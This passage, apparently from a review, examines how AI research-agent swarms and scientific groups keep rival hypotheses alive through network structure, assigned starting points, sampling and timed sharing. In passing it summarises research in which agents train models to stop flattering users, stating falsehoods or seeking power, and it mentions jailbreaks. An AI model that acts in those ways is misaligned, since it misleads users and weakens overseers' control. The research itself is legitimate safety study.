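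The case illustrates the model but is weak evidence for it. Zollman picked it because the consensus turned out to be wrong, so it can't show how many influential negative studies rightly ended work on a wrong hypothesis. It also shows a risk of sparse communication. The Greek doctor John Lykoudis treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, reportedly with great success, but could not get the results published, and the authorities fined him. He was testing the minority hypothesis, but his results did not reach the people who could have used them.

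### How narrow the effect is

Zollman reported that sparse networks were more reliable for any setting of the model's parameters. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this over a much wider range of settings. They mainly used the simpler 2007 version, in which everyone knows that the old method succeeds half the time, and the new one is either slightly better or worse by the same amount. They ran each setting at least 10,000 times.

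With ten scientists and 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51 percent of the time, and zero at 52.5 percent and above. A rough calculation shows why. Let ε be the gap between the two success rates. The standard error of an estimated rate near one half is about 0.5/√n after n trials, so it takes n = 1/ε² trials to reduce the error to half the gap. For Zollman's gap of 0.001, that is a million trials, or 100 rounds if all ten scientists test the new method. For a gap of 0.025, it is 1,600 trials, which ten scientists finish in a fraction of one round, so there is little time for them to be misled by unlucky results.

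Larger groups also gained less from a sparse network. With 100 scientists and the original gap of 0.001, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the complete network chose correctly in 99.12 percent of runs and the cycle in all of them. The cycle needed 1,977 rounds on average, about 100 times as many as the complete network's 20. Smaller batches of trials made the sparse network's advantage larger. The complete network did not do better than the cycle in any of these runs, so the effect seems to shrink to nothing rather than reverse.

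Sparse communication helps when the group is small, the rival theories are almost equally good and each batch of data is small. Rosenstock and colleagues find this awkward as advice, since scientists would share less data exactly where good data are hardest to get. They would prefer that scientists keep testing both options, or follow a rule about how much data a group needs before it accepts or rejects a theory. Either would prevent a hasty choice while still letting everyone see all the results.

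The agents in these models are short-sighted, while real researchers can see the value of an experiment that might pay off later. But farsighted agents also have a reason to explore too little. *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2024) shows that when agents can learn from their neighbours' successes, they experiment less themselves, so a denser network produces less information in total. The agents' welfare was highest at intermediate density, where they discovered enough and the discoveries still spread. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026) also reports harm from free exchange among ideally rational agents choosing between two answers.

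The harm may extend to people outside the group. *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake* (Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers) models how the public takes up uncertain science. In the model, a highly connected scientific network made an unbiased public less likely to favour the correct theory.

In other models, by contrast, sharing evidence helps. In *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, Assaad simulated groups of ten agents who each collected one piece of evidence per round about a single hypothesis, for 100 rounds. Unbiased agents who passed their evidence on to neighbours were more accurate than agents who kept it to themselves. Agents in this model keep collecting evidence whatever they believe, whereas in Zollman's model an agent that loses faith in a method stops producing data about it. The risk therefore comes from combining sharing with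 a rule that ties testing to belief, and a group can reduce it either by limiting sharing or by continuing to test methods its members doubt.

Assaad also found that when agents shared only verdicts ("I believe the hypothesis" or "I don't") and treated each one as new evidence, groups generally did worse than with no communication at all. Repeated verdicts rest partly on the same evidence, so agents who count each one separately become far too confident.

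### Ways to prolong disagreement

The claim that groups need some transient diversity holds up better against these criticisms than the case for sparse networks. Rosenstock and colleagues list it among the few robust results in this field because it holds in all the models they discuss. But in models where theories consist of arguments that attack one another, diversity is associated with success only under certain conditions. A group also gains little by disagreeing if one decisive test can settle the matter or one method is obviously better.

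Where diversity does help, there are many ways to get it, and they have very different side effects.

| What prolongs disagreement | Why rival hypotheses stay under test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer communication links | A misleading result reaches fewer agents at once | Good results spread slowly too |
| Stubborn starting beliefs | Early failures do not change minds | The group may never agree |
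| Mild confirmation bias | Agents pay less attention to evidence against their own view | A stronger bias splits the group for good |
| Distrust between subgroups | Each subgroup learns mainly from its own members | Useful results go unheard |
| Some members withhold results | The others have less evidence and explore for longer | The benefit goes to those who withhold |
| Deliberate exploration | Agents sometimes test options they think are worse | Some trials go to methods that really are worse |

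All of these slow the group down, and most do so crudely. Distrust, for example, keeps rival hypotheses alive by making agents ignore good evidence, and it has no built-in way to stop once the group has learned enough. Deliberate exploration is closest to the strategy that bandit theory supports for a single player. That strategy is to choose the option that currently looks best most of the time, try the others with a small probability, and reduce that probability as evidence builds up. A group can do the same by assigning a few members to test the less promising options and sharing the results with everyone.

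This is hard to arrange in human science. Scientists choose their own topics, and their equipment and training tie them to those topics. Those who take on unpromising work risk their careers for the good of the rest. Funding bodies can help by setting money aside for unpopular lines of research or by awarding some grants by lottery. In earlier work on the division of labour in science, Philip Kitcher asked whether the scientific reward system could spread researchers across different lines of work without that direction. A swarm operator has fewer of these problems, since an AI agent has no career to risk and can be told what to test.

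Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared five influences on a group's accuracy: network density, group size, the strength of prior beliefs, adaptive learning methods and weak ties. Reducing the number of links was only one way to improve accuracy, and they warn that improvements often used a lot of resources. An operator should therefore compare ways of improving accuracy at equal numbers of experiments. A group that runs ten times as many experiments may do better only because it has more data.

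### When agents defer to one another

Two agents that have seen the same evidence can still disagree because they started from different beliefs. Many philosophers hold that equally competent people in this position should each move toward the other's view. *The Mix Matters*, by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, tested how this affects a group by adding a step to Zollman's model. After sharing their data, the agents also shared their estimates and responded in one of three ways. Steadfast agents ignored the others' estimates, averaging agents adopted the group mean, and doubting agents kept their own estimate but became less confident in it.

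The "mix" in the title is a combination of two rules, one for beliefs and one for choosing what to test. All agents in a group followed the same two rules, and the simulations covered every combination. Groups had 3 to 12 members in a complete network. The success rates were 50.1 and 50 percent.

When agents always tested the method they rated higher, groups that deferred did significantly worse than steadfast ones. After each round of averaging, all members had the same estimates, so they all tested the same method in the next round. One misleading round could then end all work on the better method. Averaging gave members no new information to make up for this, because everyone had already seen all the data.

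When agents explored by testing the less favoured method with a probability of only 0.5 percent, groups that deferred did as well as steadfast ones. Even at that rate, a group of ten would run about half a million trials of the method it thought worse over 10,000 rounds. Justin and colleagues also tried a rule of inertia, under which an agent switches only after the other method has looked better for a set number of rounds. With a wait of ten rounds, steadfast groups still did best. With a wait of 50, steadfast groups of ten chose correctly in 95.7 percent of runs, and groups of ten that deferred did so in 93.1 percent.

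Language-model agents often adopt the majority view, and an operator may not be able to prevent this. The operator can still decide which experiments run, though, and the agents' agreement matters much less if those experiments stay varied.

### Agents that keep two theories in mind

In the models so far, variety exists between agents, and each agent acts on its current favourite. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) introduces some variety within individual agents by having each pluralist agent hold two rival theories at once. For each theory, the agent keeps a set of estimates of what it would observe if that theory were true, plus a probability that the theory is the right one. The paper compares these agents with monist agents, which keep a single set of estimates and no theories.

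The example is the eighteenth-century dispute about burning. According to the phlogiston theory, a burning material releases a substance called phlogiston, so it should get lighter. According to the oxygen theory, it takes up oxygen from the air, so it should get heavier. The simulated agents observe how far the material burns, how much gas it takes up and how its mass changes. After each observation, an agent multiplies the odds between the theories by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two theories. If the observation was three times as probable under the oxygen theory, the odds in favour of oxygen triple. The agent scores the theories before it adjusts its estimates, so fitting a theory to an observation afterwards doesn't improve the theory's score for that observation.

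The agents can share their estimates within each theory, how strongly they favour one theory over the other, or both. In one experiment, eight agents saw only gas uptake and eight saw only mass change. The true signal matched the oxygen theory. When agents shared only estimates, the mass observers came to favour oxygen and the gas observers favoured phlogiston. The two theories start with the same average prediction for gas uptake, so gas readings do little to distinguish them. When agents also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups favoured oxygen.

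In another experiment, all 24 agents first saw evidence for phlogiston, and then the mass readings reversed. Only four agents continued to see the new readings clearly. The other 20 became nearly certain of the oxygen theory within the simulated time only when agents shared their support for it. Sharing only estimates modestly improved their predictions but made them change their minds more slowly than no communication did.

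Passing on opinions helped here, although it did harm in the results on deferring and on exchanging verdicts. In Justin and colleagues' model, everyone had the same data, so an opinion added no new information. Here the four well-placed agents had evidence that the others lacked, and they happened to be right. Sharing opinions would presumably spread a wrong verdict just as well if the agents with the clearest view had a faulty instrument, as Palmer did with his stain.

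In the simulations by Hallgren and colleagues, the pluralist agents always have both theories available, and no agent chooses an experiment. The simulations therefore cannot show whether it is useful to keep a theory that currently looks wrong, which is the central question about minority hypotheses. They do show that an agent that remembers the rival theory can notice when the rival has begun to predict better, whereas an agent with a single running estimate only adjusts that estimate. In a swarm, the equivalent would be to record the current support for every hypothesis, including those no agent is working on.

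### From models to real groups

Models of this kind can show that a mechanism is possible and what conditions it needs, but not how often it happens or how large the effect is. Rosenstock and colleagues call them "how-potentially" models, meaning that they describe something that might happen in real research and is worth looking for. Nobody knows which real communities fall inside the narrow range where sparse networks help, and only experiments on communication, with people and with language models, can begin to answer that.

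A swarm operator can at least estimate roughly how hard the problem is. Suppose that repeated runs of one method give scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the operator cares about a difference of one point from a well-measured baseline. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes (1.5/0.5)² = 9 runs of the new method. If agents drop methods after a single run, luck can mislead the whole group. If the difference that matters is ten points, one run is usually enough, and there is little reason to restrict what agents share.

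Some of the models' assumptions fit swarms better than they fit human science. A bandit trial has a clear outcome that everyone reads the same way, whereas human scientists often argue about what a result means. A swarm working toward an automatic score is close to the bandit case. Other assumptions fit badly, because the options in a bandit problem are fixed from the start and independent of one another. Research produces new hypotheses along the way, and a test of one method may reveal a bug that affects them all. A method can also be worse alone but valuable in combination, like a drug that fails until doctors add a second treatment. A group facing such a problem needs to explore more than a bandit model would suggest, because even a correctly measured poor result does not show that the method is useless.

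The assumption that matters most for AI agents is that starting beliefs are drawn at random. Zollman's sparse networks preserve differences that exist at the beginning, but agents that run on the same model tend to start with the same favourite. If they all rate one method higher, they all test it in the first round, and cutting the links between them protects only the differences that arise later by chance.

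## Giving agents different starting points

An operator can stop agents from all starting with the same favourite hypothesis by giving each one its own research direction, running them on different models, making a model's output more random, or asking one model for a list of ideas and dividing them among the agents. In an Anthropic experiment in April 2026, a team with separate directions did much better than a team without them. In an August follow-up on another problem, agents started from different ideas but soon converged and did no better.

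### How independent sampling works

*Independent sampling* means having agents produce hypotheses or judgments before they see each other's. Each agent receives the problem, the data, the tools and the scoring rule, and perhaps its own direction to explore. The operator withholds the other agents' proposals and results, and anything that shows which hypothesis is popular, such as a leaderboard. The operator opens the shared record only after every agent has written down its hypothesis.

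If agents see one another's proposals before running any experiments, they can all switch to the most attractive one, leaving the swarm with a longer list of ideas but no extra tests. Each agent can instead run a few experiments on its own hypothesis first, so that it has a result to share as well as an opinion.

Working independently keeps agents from copying one another, but it doesn't make them start on different hypotheses. Suppose a model working alone starts on a certain minority hypothesis 5 percent of the time. The probability that none of nine independent agents starts on it is 0.95⁹, or 63 percent. An operator would need 59 agents for a 95 percent probability that at least one starts there by chance, but could instead assign the hypothesis to one agent.

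Chance separates agents to some extent. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran eight copies of one agent on the same programming problem. The copies' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps remained wide after a lot more computing. To find out whether the runs differed in approach, Cai and colleagues had a language model compare submissions three at a time and judge which of two was more like the third. A map built from these judgments showed five clusters, which they call "idea basins". Each run mostly stayed in one region of the map and refined what it had. Nobody chose which five approaches the agents found, and agents in a poor basin tended to stay there.

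| What the operator varies | How it separates agents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research direction | Each agent begins in a different area | Someone must write the directions, and may leave out the right one |
| Underlying model | Models differ somewhat in what they favour | Models with similar training share many favourites |
| Sampling temperature | The model picks unlikely words more often | The extra randomness also affects the code |
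| Items from a list | One model writes several ideas, and each agent gets one | The list still reflects that model's favourites |

Mixing models is easy, but it closed only part of the gap in variety in the earlier experiments on proposed hypotheses. The other three methods work when all the agents run on the same model.

### Randomness and lists

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from a set of candidates. Each candidate i has a score zᵢ, and the model picks it with probability

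pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T), summed over all candidates j

T is the *temperature*, and raising it makes unlikely words more probable. If two candidate words have probabilities of 99 and 1 percent at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 91 and 9 percent at a temperature of 2. But a model can describe the same method in many different words, so some of the extra randomness changes only the phrasing.

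In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) describe a test at Meta of how temperature affects an agent that enters machine-learning competitions. They removed the agent's other sources of variety and ran it at temperatures above and below the recommended 0.6. The share of attempts that earned a medal didn't change. Only one of the five performance measures, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, improved at higher temperatures. The researchers suspect that temperature also affected how well the agent carried out its ideas, which could have hidden a benefit from more varied ideas.

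Another approach is to ask for several answers in one prompt. In *verbalized sampling*, the model writes a list of answers and gives each a probability, and an ordinary program then draws one according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." A model asked for one joke tends to give its most typical one, while a list can also include less typical ones.

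The technique is meant to counter the narrowing that comes from training on human preferences. Raters tend to prefer answers the model was already likely to give, even when the alternatives are equally correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes this bias but also finds that narrowing isn't inevitable. Depending on the model and the data, a model's answers can even be too varied.

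Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling probably comes from having the model write a list of answers, and asking for probabilities as well may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that simply asked for all the answers. On a set of simple questions, with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the possible answers with the plain prompt and 87.2 percent when it also had to state probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 93.8 percent.

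Drawing from the list by probability is also the wrong choice for minority hypotheses, because it sends most agents to the most probable item, just as the model would have done by itself. An operator can instead ignore the probabilities and give each agent a different item.

A program should assign the starting points, because language models are bad at choosing at random. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model, when asked for a digit, produced 3 in 94.5 percent of 200 runs. If an operator told a hundred agents to pick any of ten hypotheses at random, most of them might well pick the same one. *Sample What You Say* (2026) mentions two partial remedies from other research, which are having the model write a random string before it chooses and varying the surface features of the prompt from call to call.

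Repeated sampling can also find rare ideas. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 openly available models. The poems were often repetitive, but some novel ones appeared with no change to the model or the prompt. The paper concludes that models can write varied poems but usually don't, and it recommends explicitly asking for unique content. That advice looks less promising for research ideas, because in the earlier comparison of agent set-ups, the agents told to be unlike "anything seen before" had the most similar ideas. An agent in its own session doesn't know what the others are proposing, so a general request for originality gives it no particular idea to avoid.

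### When agents propose similar ideas on purpose

Audran-Reiss and colleagues studied whether more varied ideas lead to better results, using 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 tasks from machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. The runs used six language models and 264,000 GPU-hours. Each run used a single agent, not a swarm. The agent drafted up to five initial solutions, then debugged and improved them in a branching search.

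The study measured diversity as the Shannon entropy of the kinds of machine-learning model that each agent planned to train. Agents with higher entropy won medals more often. But the data fell into two clusters, one for agents with stronger language models and one for agents with weaker ones. The stronger group used an average of 3.5 kinds of machine-learning model in their first five drafts, and the weaker group used 2.8. Stronger language models may both produce a wider range of methods and write better code, so the variety may not be what wins the medals.

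So they ran a controlled experiment on 22 of the tasks, with the language model DeepSeek R1, two search procedures and ten repetitions. The normal agents already had three features that encouraged variety:

1. Each new draft came with descriptions of the earlier drafts.
2. The prompt asked for a very simple first solution, then two of moderate complexity and two advanced ones.
3. The prompt told the agent to vary its solutions.

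To create low-diversity agents, Audran-Reiss and colleagues removed the second and third features and kept the descriptions of earlier drafts, but used them to ask for similar ideas. The low-diversity agents used at most two kinds of model in 70 percent of tasks, compared with 40 percent for the normal agents. The medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points with one search procedure and 8.4 with the other.

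About half of that loss came from two tasks on converting written text, such as numbers and abbreviations, into its spoken form. The low-diversity agents repeatedly tried to use a language model called T5 on these tasks and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried other methods that worked. Variety therefore helped partly by making up for the agents' weak engineering. That benefit may shrink as agents get better at making any method run, and DeepSeek R1 is an old model by late 2026.

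Audran-Reiss and colleagues conclude that increasing diversity improves performance, but their main experiment only reduced diversity from a default that already encouraged it. Suppose the medal rate rises steeply as an agent goes from one kind of model to three, then stays flat from three to five. An agent that normally tries three would lose medals if told to stick to one and gain nothing if told to try five. The experiment would give the same result if more diversity always helped. It also removed the instruction to begin with a simple solution, which could have lowered the medal rate even if diversity had not changed. Testing whether diversity above the default helps would require a third group that has it, with everything else kept the same.

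### Nine directions against none

Wen and colleagues' April 2026 experiment comes closer to that test because it added variety to a swarm that otherwise had no instructions about variety. The agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The task was to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer.

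The score was the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's result − teacher's result) / (best possible result − teacher's result)

The best possible result is the student's accuracy after training on the correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student could reach 80 percent with correct answers, a method that gets the student to 75 percent recovers 0.75 of the gap. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap.

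Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and could read and post on a shared forum. In one team, each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting direction. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one direction suggested using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another suggested changing the weight of different training examples. The other team got no directions.

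The directed team recovered 0.97 of the gap after five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The undirected team improved more slowly and recovered almost three times as much as the humans, or just under 0.69. Its ideas soon narrowed to a few of the eleven families that Wen and colleagues used to track entropy, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The directed team's ideas stayed varied, even though its agents could read one another's findings throughout.

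Wen and colleagues had expected many of the directions to fail, including some that worked. One method kept the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the student's own internal representation of the data, and it recovered 0.75. Another trained first on the examples the teacher was most confident about and recovered 0.68, about as much as the whole undirected team. An operator who funded only the few directions ranked highest in advance could have missed both.

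The evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests, because the experiment had only one team of each kind. Wen and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their entropy curves by resampling the agents within a team. That doesn't measure how much a second team of the same kind would differ from the first, particularly since teammates read the same forum and influence each other. One agent's lucky early discovery could have improved the whole team's results.

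The directions also contained hints. An agent told to "try interpretability tools" learned that such tools might help, and the undirected team never got that hint. The gain could come from spreading the agents out, from the hints, or from both. A third team in which every agent received all nine directions, with no instruction about which to take, would separate the two effects.

Not all of the discovered methods worked well in new settings. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second method Wen and colleagues tested recovered 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. They also took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Anthropic's production systems with the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They think they may have adapted it badly, because they tried only one simple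 way of getting the large model's own preferences. A swarm can explore widely and still find methods that depend on the particular models and data it worked with.

### Vague directions and finished ideas

During development, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance for the agents to carry out. This did much worse than giving agents vague directions. The pool leaned heavily toward a few approaches, including self-training, so the collapse happened before any agent started work. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Many ideas that sounded sensible also failed in practice, and agents committed to them kept using computing time after the first bad signs, when they could otherwise have changed direction.

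A fixed workflow also hurt. When agents had to propose an idea, plan it, write the code and run the full training in that order, they went ahead without testing their assumptions. Without the workflow, they often ran a small experiment first to check the idea's premise.

Evolutionary search is another way to keep a population of ideas varied. It repeatedly picks ideas by score, alters them and tests the results, and it can favour neglected directions even when their scores are low. Wen and colleagues nevertheless preferred to let agents choose their own next step, because a search guided only by scores can drop a direction over a fixable fault, as in their example of the failed training run. Reserving a place in the population for a minority hypothesis is therefore of limited use if nobody finds out why its first test failed. These findings come from development runs, not full-scale comparisons,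 so they are weaker evidence than the main experiment.

Together, they suggest that an operator should decide where each agent begins and let the agent decide what to do there. But the agent still has the same habits wherever it begins. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared ideas from language-model agents with research papers from 2026 and found that the agents matched the papers' problems and motivations many times more often than their approaches and research plans. Nine agents in nine directions may therefore each choose the most obvious approach in their own area. If the minority hypothesis is an unusual approach inside a popular area, assigning areas won't lead agents to it, and the operator has to name the approach.

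### When the variety wore off

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger test of starting points. Teams of five agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, trained small models to stop a particular bad behaviour, such as flattering users or stating things the models "know" to be false. Twenty-eight experienced researchers supplied 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten kinds of bad behaviour in the study.

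In 30 runs, the agents started from one of these human ideas. They had to implement it faithfully first, then improve it, and could abandon it after a fair try if something else clearly worked better. In 30 other runs on the same seven problems, agents chose their own direction. The two sets performed about equally well, so a human's choice of starting idea added nothing measurable to what the agents found for themselves. This doesn't mean that human knowledge is useless to them, since all the agents read a survey of the published literature before they began.

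Chen and colleagues tested variety directly in a smaller experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They ran three types of team seven times each. The first type had no human idea, the second had one idea shared by all five agents, and the third had a different idea for each agent. They sorted the agents' methods into eight families and computed the entropy over a moving window of eleven methods.

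Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly the value when ten of the last eleven methods come from one family. The unguided teams finished with the highest average score, though the differences were within the margin of error.

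The August experiment differed from the April one in several ways, so the two results may not conflict as they appear to. August did have more data, with seven teams of each type where April had one. But the April directions were vague, while the August ideas were detailed proposals, closer to the finished ideas that had already done badly in development. The problem was also different, and one family of methods may be best for jailbreaks, in which case the agents were right to converge on it. The August agents also read a shared survey and a leaderboard of every method before choosing each new one. An agent that sees its own method near the bottom has an obvious reason to copy those at the top. No published experiment changes these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which of them removed the effect.

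Chen and colleagues also found no link between how broadly a team explored and how well it did. Across the ten problems, scores reached about 80 percent of their final value in the first quarter of a run, while diversity stayed at around half its maximum and drifted down slightly. On jailbreaks and one other problem, agents converged on one main training method but switched to another partway through because it was scoring better.

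### Adding variety partway through

If variety at the start wears off, an operator can add more later. Chen and colleagues tried this in two extra runs by filtering new proposals. An agent could train a model only if a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 5 with web search, rated the proposed method surprising enough. Agents could resubmit as often as they liked.

The filter raised the winning method's novelty rating from 39 to 64 out of 100 on flattery and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. On the benchmarks the agents were optimising, the filtered run did better on flattery and about equally well on power seeking. In simulated conversations that tested the trained models more freely, the filtered run's method was much safer on power seeking but worse on flattery, where it barely improved on the untrained model. These results are tentative because there was only one filtered run per problem. The filter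 also pushes agents away from published work in general, rather than towards a particular neglected hypothesis.

Cai and colleagues' *fork-and-flush* method restarts the search at set times. Four agents begin separately, each with about 6 percent of the total budget, and the one with the highest score continues alone. When a third of the budget is gone, the system copies the leader's files, but not its conversation history, to four new agents. These four explore separately, the best one takes over, and the process repeats at two thirds.

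The table gives average results on 13 long research and engineering tasks at equal budgets. Cai and colleagues rescaled each task's scores to run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One long run | 0.47 |
| Best of four separate runs, each with a quarter of the budget | 0.54 |
| Fork-and-flush | 0.78 |

Separate starts alone gave a small gain, because each agent had little budget left to develop what it found. The combination had the highest average on 12 of the 13 tasks. The exception was a cryptanalysis task, where one long run averaged 155.3 and fork-and-flush 144.6, so one long run works better on some problems. The rescaling also makes small differences look large. On one task, the three averages were 72.6, 72.7 and 72.8, and that task counts as much as one where fork-and-flush doubled the score.

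Clearing the conversation matters because an agent's earlier reasoning leads it back to the same ideas. On 11 of the tasks, one long run scored 0.45. Clearing the history alone raised the score to 0.55, branching alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. But the August agents still converged even though they also began every new method in a fresh session, probably because they could all read the same leaderboard. The new branches in fork-and-flush explore without seeing each other.

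Fork-and-flush finds new approaches but doesn't protect them. After each short exploration, the system keeps the branch with the highest score and discards the other three. It therefore discards even good hypotheses if they need longer to show their value.

### Proof and disproof in separate groups

OpenAI used different starting points on a much larger scale in its work on the Navier–Stokes problem. The question is whether a smooth fluid flow can develop infinite speeds in finite time. The official problem statement has four versions. Proving version A or B would show that the flow stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down.

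According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company assigned some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth (statements A and B) and others to prove the opposite (C and D). Agents could communicate only within their own group, and OpenAI encouraged the groups to try a variety of approaches. This arrangement keeps both answers under test even if the model strongly favours one. It is unusually easy to set up in mathematics, where the rival hypothesis is the negation of the first. In most research, somebody has to think of the rival before an agent can work on it.

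The groups stayed separate for only part of the project. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later, it used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed them to the others. "Our role was like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups," OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts said, as quoted in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

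The group of about 10,000 agents that found the solution had received such insights. It proved versions C and D about 88 hours after the first agents started. The groups worked separately first and shared later, which fits the idea of transient diversity. But OpenAI also switched to a better-trained version of its model during the project, and it reported no comparison run in which all the groups started from the same prompt or shared everything from the beginning. In such a run, the agents might have found the proof just as quickly, or they might not have found it at all.

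## Limiting who sees whose results, and when

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes groups worked separately at first and shared insights later. Experiments on smaller problems have compared separation with constant contact, with conflicting results. Contact does the most harm when a problem has many tempting but mediocre solutions and everyone copies whoever is ahead. It does less harm when members copy inexactly, and it can add variety when agents get credit for finding something the others have missed. With language models, the results also depend on whether the agents start from different points.

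### The dispute over sparse networks

Researchers often picture group problem solving as a search over a landscape, where each point is a possible solution and its height is its score. A smooth landscape has one peak, which anyone can reach by always stepping uphill. A rugged landscape has many peaks, so a searcher who only steps uphill often gets stuck on a low one.

In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups on such landscapes. Each agent saw the solutions of its neighbours in a communication network. If the best of these beat its own, the agent copied it. Otherwise, it tried one small change to its own solution and kept the change if the score rose. On rugged landscapes, less connected groups ended up with better solutions, for much the same reason as in Zollman's model. A good early solution spread slowly, which gave agents elsewhere in the network time to climb other peaks.

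Mason and Watts tested this prediction on people in 2012 and found the reverse. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeats their game with language models and describes how it works. Sixteen players search a hidden landscape on a grid of 101 by 101 cells for 15 rounds. In each round, every player picks a cell and receives its payoff of at most 100. Each player also sees the past choices and payoffs of three others. The eight networks Mason and Watts used each had 24 links, but the average number of steps between two players ranged from 2.20 to 3.87. Groups with shorter paths earned more, even on complex landscapes.

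He and colleagues reanalysed 232 of the original games and estimated that each extra step lowered a group's score by 4.65 points. The estimate is statistically significant if every game counts as a separate observation (p = 0.010), but not if each of the eight networks counts once (p = 0.082). Mason and Watts also did not compare sparse networks with dense ones, since every player had three neighbours.

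Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, varied the timing of contact instead. Groups of three people looked for the shortest tour through 25 cities on a map and had 17 rounds to improve their answers. In some groups, members saw each other's tours in every round, in others every third round, and in others never. In a second set of trials, players could also reload their own best tour with one click.

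| Contact | Found the shortest tour | Different tours tried per group | Found it when players could reload their best tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Groups with contact every third round found the shortest tour significantly more often than groups in constant contact. They also found it more often than isolated groups, but that difference could be due to chance. Contact clearly improved the average tour, and contact every third round improved it as much as constant contact did. If someone needs only one good answer from the group, there is little reason, on this evidence, to prefer occasional contact to none.

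The players who were already ahead gained too. In groups with occasional contact, they improved most in the rounds when they could see the others' tours, even though none was better than their own. Bernstein and colleagues found that the others' tours contained correct stretches that the leading tour lacked, and leaders in these groups had more of these stretches to learn from than leaders in constant contact. A losing research method can likewise contain a useful part, such as a better way to clean the data.

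When players could reload their best tour (last column of the table), they explored less and the benefit of occasional contact disappeared. AI agents nearly always keep their best code, so swarms may not benefit from occasional contact either.

### What a group copies

*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) argues that the earlier studies conflict because the groups copied in different ways. Poorly connected networks do better when members copy the best solution they can see, while well-connected networks do better when members copy the most common solution among their contacts.

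When everyone copies the best solution, it spreads through a well-connected group within a few rounds and replaces the others. If everyone instead copies the most common solution, a new and better one spreads little until several members hold it, so the group keeps its variety for longer, even when communication is fast. Lazer and Friedman's agents copied their best neighbour exactly, whereas Mason and Watts's players copied partially and with errors, which Mason and Watts thought preserved enough variety to make fast communication safe.

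People don't always copy so loosely, though. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020) reports an experiment in which people competed on a data science problem, which is closer to a swarm's usual work than picking cells on a grid. In every trial, groups in inefficient networks, where information takes more steps to travel, beat groups in efficient ones. Difficulty may account for part of the difference. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, a review by Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), concludes that dense networks do best on smooth landscapes and less efficient ones on rugged landscapes. It also recommends pairing a fast network with a cautious copying rule, because the worst results come from a fast network whose members all follow the leader.

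An operator who can't easily cut communication could instead change the copying rule. In *Better than Best*, Wu (2023) tested one such rule in Lazer and Friedman's model. Each solution was one of about a million possible strings of 20 zeros and ones. Wu gave two communities of 100 agents the same landscape, network and starting solutions. At set intervals, agents in one community copied the best solution among their neighbours, while agents in the other copied a random neighbour whose solution was better than their own. Between these rounds, all agents changed one digit at a time and kept the changes that helped.

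The community that copied the best performers was ahead early on, but the one that copied at random usually finished higher. More links badly hurt the community that copied the best performers but barely hurt the other. When agents copied less often than every round, random copying did better in every combination of settings that Wu tried.

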